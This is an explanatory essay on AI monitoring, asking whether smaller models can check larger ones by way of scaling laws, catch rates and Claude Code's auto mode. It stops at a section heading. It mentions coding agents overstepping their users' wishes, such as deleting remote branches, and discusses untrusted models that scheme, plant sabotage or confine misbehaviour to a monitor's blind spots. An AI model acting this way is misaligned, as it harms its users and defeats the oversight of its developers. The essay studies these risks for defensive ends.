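# How diminishing returns to compute affect whether smaller models can check larger ones

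## What it means for a smaller model to check a larger one

AI developers use some AI models, called *monitors*, to check the work of others, called *monitored models*. A monitor looks for problems ranging from honest mistakes, such as deleting the wrong files, to deliberate attempts to do something the user never asked for and hide it. The monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the model it checks, and developers have reasons to want a smaller or older one. How much smaller or older it can be depends partly on diminishing returns, because each extra unit of computing power used in training improves a model less than the last. If returns diminish fast enough, a model trained with somewhat less computing power may still be good enough to catch the errors and misbehaviour of the strongest models.

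Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, offers a working example. It is a coding agent, a language model that writes code and runs commands on a user's computer over many steps. Originally it asked the user to approve each risky command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement for those prompts. Before a command that could do real damage runs, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a cut-down transcript of the user's messages and the agent's commands and decides whether to block the command. If it decides to block, it rereads the same transcript, reasons in writing, and makes a fresh decision. Anthropic built auto mode to prevent incidents like one in its internal log, in which a user asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of a codebase) and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant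 only the local ones.

The Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, reports that the monitor is Sonnet 4.6 whichever model is the agent. Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier, below the Opus models that a user can choose as the agent. Anthropic has not published how much compute it used to train these models, so outsiders cannot tell how much smaller the monitor is.

Researchers often ask the monitor for a number instead of a yes or no. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of monitors weaker than the agents they watch, the monitor receives the user's task and some view of the agent's run (the sequence of actions the agent took and the outputs it got back). The monitor then returns a *suspicion score*, and a higher score means a stronger case for passing the run to a human.

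### Why the monitor might be the smaller model

The most obvious reason to check a larger model with a smaller one is cost. AI agents produce far more text than people can read, and using AI to read it is expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack carried out by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI usage to analyse the evidence. That was one investigation, whereas routine monitoring runs all the time. By OpenAI's own figure, its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing bill (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Using cheaper models would reduce that bill, and developers already have some. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6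 System Card* (2026) covers a flagship model (Sol), a lower-cost model (Terra), and a third that is the fastest and cheapest to run (Luna).

Speed matters when the check comes before the action, as in auto mode, because the agent has to wait for the result. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines a setup where speed matters less, because monitors review transcripts after the agent has acted and human reviewers look at whatever the monitors flag.

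A developer who suspects that its strongest model might be working against it gains little by asking a copy of that model to check its work. AI control research introduced the pairing of a trusted weaker model with an untrusted stronger one. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* explained this research to a general audience. A *trusted model* is one that people believe is not working against its overseers. This belief can come from testing, but it rests mostly on the model's limited abilities. Short of a fundamental breakthrough, Redwood Research knew of only one way to rule out hidden scheming with confidence, which was to show that a model is incapable of it. That basis for trust weakens as small models improve.

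So the property that makes a monitor trustworthy is also a reason to doubt its usefulness. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent testers check whether developers' monitors would detect a rogue agent and, as a separate claim, whether the monitors are themselves trusted.

Current practice tends to favour capable monitors. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent, meaning one of the most capable available, to monitor another. Some developers stack several checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal signals, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human response. In such a stack,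 a small model could do most of the reading and a large one could take the hard cases, but it is not yet known whether the small model would be reliable enough.

### Two conversions

Suppose a developer trains a monitor with a tenth of the *training compute* of the model it will check. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and the monitored model's training compute divided by the monitor's is the *compute ratio*, here 10. Knowing that number does not yet tell the developer how much misbehaviour will get past. Two conversions stand in between:

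compute ratio → capability gap → catch rate

The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between the monitored model and the monitor on a stated measure. The *catch rate* is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags.

Diminishing returns to compute directly affect only how much capability a model gains from more compute. Even a perfect forecast of the capability gap between two models would not settle whether the smaller one can detect the larger one's misbehaviour. A slightly more capable model could evade its monitor if it can work out what the monitor misses and confine its misbehaviour to that. But a much weaker monitor could still catch bad actions that are easy to recognise. For example, it doesn't take great skill to see that a command wipes a company's database, even if the agent that issued it is a better programmer than anyone reading the transcript.

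### From compute to capability

The best-studied link between compute and performance concerns *loss*, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Loss is the average, over a test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, build their case on the standard form of the relationship, a power law:

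L = A·C^(−α) + L0

L is the loss and C is the training compute. L0 is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because human text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect predictor. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the *reducible loss*. The constant A sets its scale, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

A small α means that the reducible loss falls slowly as compute grows. With α = 0.1, a round number chosen for illustration, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, which removes about a fifth of it. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^10, or roughly a thousand, times the compute, and each further halving takes another thousandfold increase.

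The same slowness helps whoever is behind. If the monitored model has compute C and the monitor has C/r, where r is the compute ratio, and both follow the same law, the difference in their losses is

A·C^(−α) · (r^α − 1)

With r = 10 and α = 0.1, the bracket is about 0.26, so the monitor's reducible loss is 26% higher than the monitored model's. If both models grow tenfold, the ratio between them stays the same, but the factor in front shrinks by a fifth, and so does the gap in loss. This is the main mathematical reason to hope that a smaller model can keep up with a larger one. The calculation assumes that the two models learn from the same kind of data by equally good methods.

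Training compute alone is an incomplete guide to a model's capability, so researchers also use *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. Gundlach and colleagues adopt an estimate that algorithmic progress alone doubles effective compute about every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. At that pace, a model trained today would have about the same effective compute as one trained two years and three months ago with ten times as many operations. Being smaller and being older are therefore different disadvantages. A developer that wants a weak monitor because weakness makes it trustworthy may choose an old model, while one that wants a cheap monitor will prefer a small new model, which may well be more capable. Small models also often learn from the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation, in which case their own training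 compute understates what went into them.

Loss is also only a proxy for ability, which is what people care about. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that most capabilities rise consistently as loss falls, but the rate can vary, so a shrinking gap in loss does not guarantee a shrinking gap in ability. Measures of ability can be *bounded*, with a ceiling such as 100% correct on a test, or *unbounded*, with no ceiling. Two unbounded measures matter especially for monitoring.

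One measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a set probability, usually 50%. A model with a four-hour time horizon at that probability succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

The other is the *Elo rating*, which comes from chess. Each player has a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often each player wins. If players 1 and 2 have ratings R1 and R2, then

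P(player 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R2 − R1)/400))

The Elo formula gives a player a 50% chance of beating an equally rated opponent, a 64% chance with a 100-point lead, and a 91% chance with a 400-point lead. Only the difference in ratings matters, so a 400-point lead gives the same chance of winning between two beginners as between two grandmasters. The formula suits monitoring because detection can be treated as a game that the monitor wins if it catches the other model and loses if it is fooled.

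The choice of metric can determine whether a smaller model appears able to check a larger one. Two models that score 98% and 99% on a test look nearly equal, but the first makes twice as many errors, and that difference could be decisive on a long task where a single error ruins the whole task. For this reason, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that a finding of convergence or divergence may come from the metric rather than the models.

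### From capability to detection

To turn suspicion scores into decisions, someone has to set a threshold above which the monitor flags a run. People have limited time to review flagged runs, so they usually fix the *false positive rate*, the share of innocent runs that the monitor flags, and then ask what share of bad runs it can catch at that rate. *Back to Basics* defines its goal as catching as many bad runs as possible while flagging no more than a fixed share of innocent ones.

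In a hypothetical test, a developer runs its monitor over 1,000 runs that it knows to be innocent and 50 in which testers have planted sabotage. The monitor scores each run from 0 to 100. Staff can handle a false positive rate of 1%, so they set the threshold at a score that only 10 innocent runs exceed, say 72. If 35 of the 50 bad runs score above 72, the catch rate is 70%. The next month, staff can handle a rate of only 0.1%, so they raise the threshold to 90, which only one innocent run exceeds. If 20 bad runs score above 90, the catch rate falls to 40%, even though the monitor, the agent and the compute ratio are the same. A catch rate therefore means very little without its false positive rate, since a monitor could catch every bad run by flagging all runs. Misbehaviour is also likely to be rarer in real traffic than in a test. Among 100,000 real runs with 10 bad ones, a threshold of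 72 would yield about seven catches and a thousand false alarms.

Auto mode makes the same tradeoff in two steps, a quick yes-or-no check followed by written reasoning. On 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 8.5% after the quick check and 0.4% after the written reasoning. But in 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the quick check to 17% with the full process. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the full process missed 5.7%. A monitor's catch rate therefore depends on the set of bad runs used to test it, and rates from studies that use different sets cannot be compared directly.

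A monitor also doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among their ordinary approval prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than they would at work, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

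It is unclear how much of auto mode's remaining error comes from the size of the monitor. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, Sonnet had recognised the dangerous action but misjudged whether something the user had said earlier amounted to permission. A stronger model might judge that better, or it might be missing the same context.

### Checking is not training

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones and found that the strong models often outperformed the weaker ones, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalization. This differs from monitoring because a strong model trained this way may learn to avoid the mistakes in its labels. A monitor's verdict is the final output, so when it passes a bad run, no stronger model corrects the mistake. Success at weak-to-strong training is therefore not evidence that weak monitors work.

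There are three main views on whether smaller models can check larger ones, and for how long. The optimistic view extends the argument of Gundlach and colleagues to monitoring, holding that diminishing returns keep models with modest training budgets close enough to the best models to check them. A more sceptical view starts from the warning in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* and holds that the gap closes mainly on measures with a ceiling, but persists on those that matter for catching a capable model. The third view is that a monitor's size matters less than the information it receives, such as the agent's written reasoning, its actions or the surrounding context.

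## The view that smaller models stay close enough

The best case for this view comes from *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a paper about the spread of AI capability, not monitoring. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that, under current training methods, the lead held by a few rich companies would eventually become small, and models with modest training budgets (the "meek" ones) would come close to the best in the world. They worried that dangerous abilities would spread as well. Applying their argument to monitors requires extra premises, some of which look weaker than anything in the paper.

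### A fixed budget against a growing one

The paper compares two developers who both start with $1,000, which at roughly 10^17 operations per dollar buys 10^20 operations of training compute. One of them spends $1,000 on every new model forever. The other spends more each year. Both train on the same kind of text, and the loss of their models follows a power law with these constants:

L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

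Better hardware multiplies the number of operations a dollar buys by 1.4 each year, and better algorithms multiply the value of each operation by 2.8. Both developers get these gains, so even the $1,000 model has 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times more effective compute each year. The frontier developer also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the spending figure by dividing the fivefold yearly growth in compute used for deep learning models between 2010 and 2022 by the 1.4-fold hardware gain.

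After t years, the difference between the two losses is

ΔL = A·C0^(−α) · [3.92^(−αt) − 14^(−αt)]

where C0 is the starting compute, A is 1070 and α is 0.155. At the start both terms in the bracket equal 1 and there is no gap. The frontier's term falls faster at first, so a gap opens. But soon that term has little left to lose while the other is still falling, and the gap closes again.

The peak comes where the derivative is zero. Writing m for ln 3.92 (about 1.366) and f for ln 14 (about 2.639), that condition is

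m·e^(−αmt) = f·e^(−αft)

and solving for t gives

t = ln(f/m) / (α·(f − m)) = 0.658 / (0.155 × 1.273) ≈ 3.3 years

The starting budget affects when the frontier's lead peaks only because it determines how long ago that budget was enough to train a state-of-the-art model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that $1,000 was enough in 2017, so the frontier's lead over a model with that budget would have peaked around 2020. For the $25,000 to $50,000 that OpenAI's GPT-2 cost in 2019, the peak falls in the early to mid 2020s.

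The gap in loss peaks at about 0.20, when the frontier developer is spending about 70 times as much as the other. By year ten it is spending about 340,000 times as much, and the gap is down to 0.09. By year twenty the gap would be 0.012, but the frontier budget would have passed $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, so the far end of the curve shouldn't be taken literally. This isn't a serious problem for the argument, because Gundlach and colleagues also tried versions in which investment growth slows or stops after five years, and the gap hardly changed.

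### A monitor with a tenth of the compute

Unlike the developer with $1,000, a developer choosing a monitor can increase the monitor's training budget along with the agent's, keeping the compute ratio fixed. The gap then shrinks from the start instead of rising first.

Suppose the monitored model is trained with 10^25 operations and the monitor with 10^24. The formula gives a reducible loss of 0.143 for the monitored model and 0.204 for the monitor, a gap of 0.061. If compute grows a hundredfold for both, to 10^27 and 10^26, the reducible losses fall to 0.070 and 0.100, and the gap shrinks to 0.030 even though the ratio of compute is still tenfold. As a geometric average, the larger model gives the correct next token about 6% more probability than the monitor does in the first case and about 3% more in the second.

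The exponent of 0.155 matters a great deal here, and researchers disagree about it. It comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, which related loss to a model's number of parameters, N (the adjustable numbers inside it), and its number of training tokens, D:

L = E + a/N^0.339 + b/D^0.285

When a developer splits its compute optimally between N and D, both terms shrink at the same rate. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) shows that the exponent on compute is then (0.339 × 0.285)/(0.339 + 0.285), or 0.155. But in *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) rebuilt 240 of the original study's data points from a published chart and found that its constants fitted them poorly, partly because DeepMind's fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their fit has a floor of 1.82 and implies an exponent of 0.178.

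A 2020 OpenAI study by Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.057. Pearce and Song trace most of the difference to the study's small models, the parameters left out of its count, and its use of a formula with no floor on the loss. Members of the *Meek Models* group later measured 0.093 in their own small experiments.

| Exponent | Origin | Years until the fixed-budget gap peaks | Extra reducible loss with a tenth of the compute | Fall in the tenfold gap when both models grow tenfold |
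|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.057 | OpenAI, 2020 | 9.1 | 14% | 12% |
| 0.093 | Small experiments, 2025 | 5.6 | 24% | 19% |
| 0.155 | Chinchilla, original fit | 3.3 | 43% | 30% |
| 0.178 | Chinchilla data, refitted | 2.9 | 51% | 34% |

(For the exponent of 0.057, Gundlach and colleagues give about ten years until the peak, slightly more than their formula yields.)

A lower exponent means a smaller loss gap from a tenfold compute handicap, but the gap then shrinks more slowly as compute grows. The gap shrinks in every row, so the qualitative conclusion holds despite the disagreement over the exponent. With the full set of refitted constants, the gap is about 0.048 at 10^25 operations and 0.021 at 10^27, slightly smaller than with the paper's own constants.

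The bigger worry is extrapolation. The Chinchilla study's models had up to about 16 billion parameters and up to 500 billion training tokens, so its largest possible run would have taken about 5 × 10^22 operations. The example above starts 200 times higher. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified version of the law and finds that, at frontier scale, the two versions give best ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of a hundred. Their predictions of loss may differ much less, but it would still be unwise to rely on the third decimal place of a gap at 10^27 operations.

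The gap keeps growing if the agents improve while the monitor stays the same. This could happen if a developer tests one model thoroughly, decides to trust it, and keeps using it as the monitor. A monitor that stays at 10^24 operations has a gap of 0.061 against an agent at 10^25 and 0.134 against one at 10^27. Diminishing returns limit this growth, because the gap can never exceed the monitor's own reducible loss of 0.204.

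### Who gains from better algorithms

The $1,000 developer keeps up only because it shares in algorithmic progress of 2.8-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that rate from a large set of published models and judged that the gains depended negligibly, if at all, on scale.

Gundlach and some of the same co-authors soon found reason to doubt this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025), they removed individual innovations from small language models to measure how much each improved efficiency. Even after adding estimates from the literature, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, while the earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. Most of the rest seems to come from innovations that improve efficiency more as compute grows. The Transformer, the design behind today's language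 models, needed about 8 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They estimate that algorithms at very small scales may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, which is slower than hardware.

This would hurt the developer with $1,000. A 20-fold gain over ten years is about 1.35-fold a year. If the small developer gains 1.35-fold a year while the frontier gains 2.8-fold, the gap peaks after 4.6 years instead of 3.3 and is twice as large at its peak. This case is deliberately harsh, because $1,000 buys far more compute than the scale where the 20-fold estimate applies. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which builds on *Meek Models* and shares its three authors, accepts that gains depend on scale but argues that the long-run result still holds. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also accepts that progress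 has favoured large training runs, but suggests that developers short of compute might find algorithms that make better use of small runs.

This is much less of a problem for a monitor than for the $1,000 model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found the strong dependence on scale when it compared Transformers with LSTMs. When it compared a modern Transformer with one stripped of the main improvements since 2017, the two scaled almost identically. If a developer uses the same methods to build a monitor and an agent ten times larger, both should therefore get nearly the same benefit. The developer can also use all its own discoveries in the monitor, whereas a small outside developer may never learn what the frontier companies have discovered. The evidence is limited, because the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters and covered innovations only up to 2023.

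### What a fixed price buys

For a developer that wants a small monitor because it is cheap to run, the relevant cost is that of running the model, not training it. Gundlach and colleagues have a second version of their argument that applies here, about a user who pays a fixed price per token, such as one cent per million tokens.

The price of running a model depends mainly on its number of parameters. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of a given level of performance falls ninefold a year, the slowest estimate they had, and treat this as a ninefold yearly increase in the size of model the user can afford. The best split of training compute increases data in proportion to parameters, so a model ten times larger corresponds to a hundred times the training compute. The user's effective compute therefore grows by 9² × 2.8, or about 227-fold a year, against 14-fold for the frontier.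 The gap closes quickly and disappears once the user can afford to run the best model available.

The authors concede that this counts some training progress twice. Dropping the 2.8 leaves 81-fold, still well ahead of the frontier. The ninefold figure also looks reasonable given later price data. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year, although on one hard science test the progress of models under a fixed cost had levelled off.

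Developers make models cheap to run partly by training small models for much longer than their size would suggest, so a monitor can be cheap per token and still be extensively trained. This helps with the cost of monitoring, but it is little evidence of whether the monitor can be trusted.

A smaller monitor might also compensate for its size by reasoning for longer. Gundlach and colleagues adopt a hypothesis from Villalobos and Atkinson that developers can trade training compute for compute used to run the model, one for one. On that hypothesis, a monitor with a tenth of the larger model's training compute could match it by using ten times the compute on each check. This wouldn't help a developer trying to save money, but it might suit one that wants a monitor too limited to scheme, as long as the extra reasoning doesn't also make the monitor better at scheming.

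### From loss to ability

Gundlach and colleagues offer several reasons to think that if two models are close in loss, which measures how well they predict text, they are also close in useful abilities.

Direct measures of competence can follow curves similar to those for loss. The error rate of image classifiers also falls as a power law towards a floor. There is also evidence from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to religion. Researchers estimated the loss of various models from their size and training data, and fitted their exam scores with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. When a smaller model and a frontier model are both on the flat bottom of the curve, both score badly and the gap between them is small. The gap becomes large when the frontier model climbs the steep part first, and shrinks again as the smaller model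 follows and both approach the top.

The paper then considers tasks that require several correct answers in a row. If a model answers one question correctly with probability s, it answers p questions correctly with probability s^p. Suppose the frontier model scores 80% on single questions and the smaller one 75%. On five in a row they score 33% and 24%, so the gap grows from 5 points to 9. In the paper's mathematical model, longer tasks make the frontier model's advantage last longer but lower its peak. The peak is lower partly because no model in the data scored above 80% on single questions, so none could score above 33% on five. Working out what a long chain of commands does is more like the five-question task, so a monitor might take longer to catch up than its exam scores suggest.

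Because an exam has a maximum score, convergence on it could simply mean that the exam has become too easy. The authors' answer is a test with no such ceiling, adapted from Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. The original question was how much of a model's output a judge would need to read before telling it from a human's. Gundlach and colleagues ask instead how much human text an ideal observer would need to see before deciding which of two models predicts it better. If the observer accepts a probability δ of choosing wrongly, the expected number of tokens is

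N = [(1 − δ)·ln((1 − δ)/δ) + δ·ln(δ/(1 − δ))] / ΔL

With δ at 5%, the numerator is 2.65. For the monitor with a tenth of the compute, N is about 43 tokens when the gap in loss is 0.061 and 88 when it is 0.030. As the gap shrinks towards zero, the amount of text needed to tell the models apart grows without limit.

These numbers are much less comforting than the trend. An ideal observer would need only 88 tokens, which is a short paragraph. Barnett and Besiroglu guess that people learn from the evidence between 10 and 290 times more slowly, which would raise the requirement to between about 900 and 25,000 tokens. But agents' transcripts can run to millions of tokens, long enough for even a 3% difference in average prediction to show. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that the observer needs less text if it concentrates on specialised knowledge, which spotting a subtle backdoor in code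 requires.

### The paper's own data

Gundlach and colleagues checked the argument against scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard. They compared the best model overall with the best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. The gap was widest in 2023 and 2024 and then closed rapidly, as expected under the fixed-price version of the argument. They found this remarkable because the best models could use more extended reasoning, which should have helped them pull ahead.

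The comparison by training compute gave weaker support for convergence. Companies rarely publish training compute, so the authors used parameter count as a rough substitute, which only open models disclose. By this measure, the gap between small models and the best looked constant or possibly growing, and the authors call the result inconclusive. It doesn't refute their view, because they estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model was state of the art in about 2023 and so expect the gap to peak only around 2027. But all the data supporting convergence come from the comparison by price, where competition between sellers, training on larger models' outputs and the exam's ceiling could each produce part of the effect. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's brief *AI* (2026), a plain-language summary of the paper, describes the price data as suggestive but still sparse.

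### The further premises that monitoring needs

This paper supports a claim about monitors only if a small average gap in prediction means there is no large gap in the skills that detection requires. Gundlach and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt this. Only a small share of the tokens in ordinary text involve elementary arithmetic, but a model must have learned the rules of arithmetic to predict those tokens well.

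A small difference in average loss can include large differences on particular skills. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on some skill, and a model with the skill gives the right token a probability of 90%, while a model without it gives 10%. The difference in loss on those tokens is ln 9, or about 2.2, but averaged over all text it is only 0.0022. More than a dozen missing skills of that size could fit within the gap of 0.030 between the 10^27 model and its monitor. Most of them might not matter for monitoring, but one could be the ability to recognise a certain kind of sabotage.

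A smaller monitor's blind spots may be tolerable when the larger model makes honest mistakes, because only a model trying to avoid detection would aim for them. Gundlach and colleagues make an explicit exception for adversarial settings, where a competitor can win by finding situations its opponent doesn't know. They write that a player with exponentially growing compute might keep pulling away in such contests, since a tiny difference in performance can decide who wins, as in a running race. They add that diminishing returns may set in again once players approach perfect play. Nobody knows how far today's models are from perfect play at hiding or detecting sabotage, or whether the idea applies to those tasks.

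Their other exception is for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks, and for training on synthetic data. They say they are uncertain whether their theoretical model holds there. The convergence argument depends on human text containing only so many abilities to learn, which leaves larger models picking up ever rarer ones. These training methods remove that limit, because a model can acquire skills that no human text contains. This matters for monitoring because developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning to train coding agents, which are among the models most in need of checking. A developer could give the monitor similar training, but the formula for text can't be used to estimate how far behind a smaller model would then be.

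Even if all of these premises hold, a trusted monitor that catches up with larger models in general ability will probably catch up in the ability to scheme too, which makes it harder to trust. The optimistic view therefore needs a range of capability in which a model can recognise a stronger model's misbehaviour but cannot yet plan and conceal its own. Loss curves cannot show where that range lies, or how long it will last as both models grow.

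## The view that the gap persists on the measures that matter

In July 2026 Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson revisited their argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, written with Alex Fogelson and Zachary Brown. They still expect the gap in loss between a heavily funded model and a cheap one to close eventually. But they show that on other common measures of the same two models the gap never closes, and on some it grows without limit. Like the earlier paper, this one is about the spread of AI capability, so applying it to monitors requires deciding which kind of measure best describes a monitor's success.

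### When a gap closes

The authors treat performance as a function P(C) of effective training compute. They assume that the curve is smooth and never falls, since a developer whose bigger model turned out worse could go on using the smaller one. As in *Meek Models*, two developers start with the same compute, C0, but only one keeps raising its spending. Its effective compute grows by a factor b each year, and the other's by a smaller factor, a. The authors call a measure *meek* if

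P(b^t·C0) − P(a^t·C0) → 0 as t grows

for every starting point and every pair of growth rates with b > a > 1. Any other measure is *mighty*. On a mighty measure the gap may grow forever, but it may also settle at a constant.

Every bounded measure is meek, meaning that the gap between a richer and a poorer developer eventually closes on it. Both developers move along the same curve towards the same ceiling, and once the richer one is close to it, extra compute barely improves its score. This holds however far apart the budgets are, as long as the poorer developer's effective compute keeps growing. The growth doesn't have to be exponential, since growth as a power of time provably gives the same result, though convergence then takes longer.

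An unbounded measure can be meek too, but only if it grows more slowly than log log C. (The proof also needs a technical condition that rules out irregular growth.) To see where the double logarithm comes from, take the logarithm of the two compute levels:

t·ln b + ln C0 and t·ln a + ln C0

The logarithms of the two compute budgets still move apart, but their ratio approaches ln b / ln a, where b and a are the budgets' growth factors. Taking a second logarithm turns that ratio into a difference, so on a measure that grows like log log C, the gap settles at a constant. With the growth factors of 14 and 3.92 from *Meek Models*, that constant is ln(2.64/1.37), or about 0.66. On a measure that grows more slowly, the gap closes. Very few measures grow as slowly as log log C. Squaring the compute, for example from 10^25 operations to 10^50, adds only 0.69 to log log C.

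The theorem is about a developer on a fixed budget. A monitor that always gets a fixed fraction of the frontier's compute can keep up more easily, because its gap is P(C) − P(C/r), where r is the compute ratio. If P is log C, that gap is log r at every scale. The dividing line between shrinking and growing gaps therefore moves up from log log C to log C.

| How the measure grows | Example | Long-run gap, monitor on a fixed budget | Long-run gap, monitor at a fixed fraction |
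|---|---|---|---|
| Towards a ceiling | Score on a fixed test | Closes | Closes |
| Like log log C | None in common use | Constant | Closes |
| Like log C | Elo rating in many games | Grows | Constant |
| Like a power of C | Time horizon | Grows | Grows |

### Two measures of one ability

Many meek measures have a mighty counterpart that describes the same ability. A model that is right 99% of the time has an error rate of 1%, or two "nines" of reliability, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has three nines. The error rate can't fall below zero, but the number of nines, log10(1/ε) for an error rate ε, has no upper limit.

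The authors connect both measures to compute with a simplified picture of a test question. The answer takes T tokens, and one wrong token spoils it. If the model gives each correct token a probability of e^(−L), where L is the reducible loss, its accuracy is e^(−LT). When LT is small the error rate is about LT, so

log(1/ε) ≈ α·log C − log(A·T)

The nines therefore rise in a straight line with log C. The line is not steep. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.155, halving the error rate takes 2^(1/0.155), or roughly 90 times, the compute. (The refitted exponent of 0.178 gives about 50 times.)

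The monitor with a tenth of the compute has 43% more reducible loss at every scale, so if errors are proportional to reducible loss, it makes 43% more errors. Suppose the monitored model gets some kind of judgement wrong 1% of the time and the monitor 1.43%. After both are scaled up much further, their error rates fall to 0.01% and 0.0143%. The gap has shrunk a hundredfold in percentage points, but the monitor still makes 43% more errors. The difference is negligible for a single judgement, but over a million judgements the monitor makes 143 errors and the monitored model makes 100.

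This derivation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent and that average loss can substitute for loss on the tokens that matter. The second assumption is doubtful for monitoring, because a smaller model can lack a skill the larger one has even when their average losses are close.

The same error rates give a different impression when converted into task length. If a task has n steps, each with an error rate of ε, and any error is fatal, a model completes the whole task with probability q when

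n = log q / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log q / ε

For a 50% chance of success, n is about 0.69/ε. At the first pair of error rates, the monitored model can complete 69 steps and the monitor 48. At the second pair, they can complete about 6,900 and 4,900. The gap grows from 21 steps to about 2,000, while the ratio between the two lengths stays at 1.43.

The formula comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, who also ran an experiment on long, simple tasks. They gave language models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, so a one-step test would have shown little difference between them. But larger models kept the total right for many more turns. Even the best of them, with 32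 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without written reasoning.

Real tasks don't have a constant error rate per step. Sinha and colleagues found that models without extended reasoning made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. The opposite pattern appears on the varied software tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Toby Ord gave up his earlier suggestion that agents fail at a constant rate, because an analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has kept going. The rate of decline was similar across models, so a model that fails less often still has a proportionally longer horizon. But the formula becomes unreliable at high success rates. Ord compares two curves that fit the data about equally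 well, and one gives a 99% time horizon only a twentieth as long as the other's. This uncertainty is a problem for monitoring, where even a 1% false positive rate can be too high.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* includes a stylised projection of both kinds of measure from a single trend. It starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and assumes that the frontier's 50% time horizon doubles every seven months. A developer on a fixed budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed. The authors' constants give these values:

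| | Frontier, 2028 | Fixed budget, 2028 | Frontier, 2033 | Fixed budget, 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |
| Success on four-hour tasks | 87% | 41% | 99.9% | 92% |

Between 2028 and 2033 the gap on four-hour tasks shrinks from 47 points to 8, while the gap in time horizon grows about 400-fold. These numbers are not meant as forecasts.

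The same contrast between rating and win rate appears in games. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a quantity called Bradley–Terry strength. If two players have strengths γ1 and γ2, the first wins with probability γ1/(γ1 + γ2). A player's strength, and so its rating, can rise without limit, but its chance of beating a fixed opponent can't exceed 100%.

A chess program with less computing power can do nearly as well as a stronger program against the best human player and still do badly against the stronger program. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points. It gives ratings of 3,547 for Stockfish, the leading program in 2021, and 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen at his peak, the highest any human has reached. By the Elo formula, Stockfish would score about 98% against Carlsen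 at that rating. A program with a tenth of the computing power, rated 242 points lower than Stockfish, would score about 92% against him but only about 20% against Stockfish.

### Where a catch rate fits

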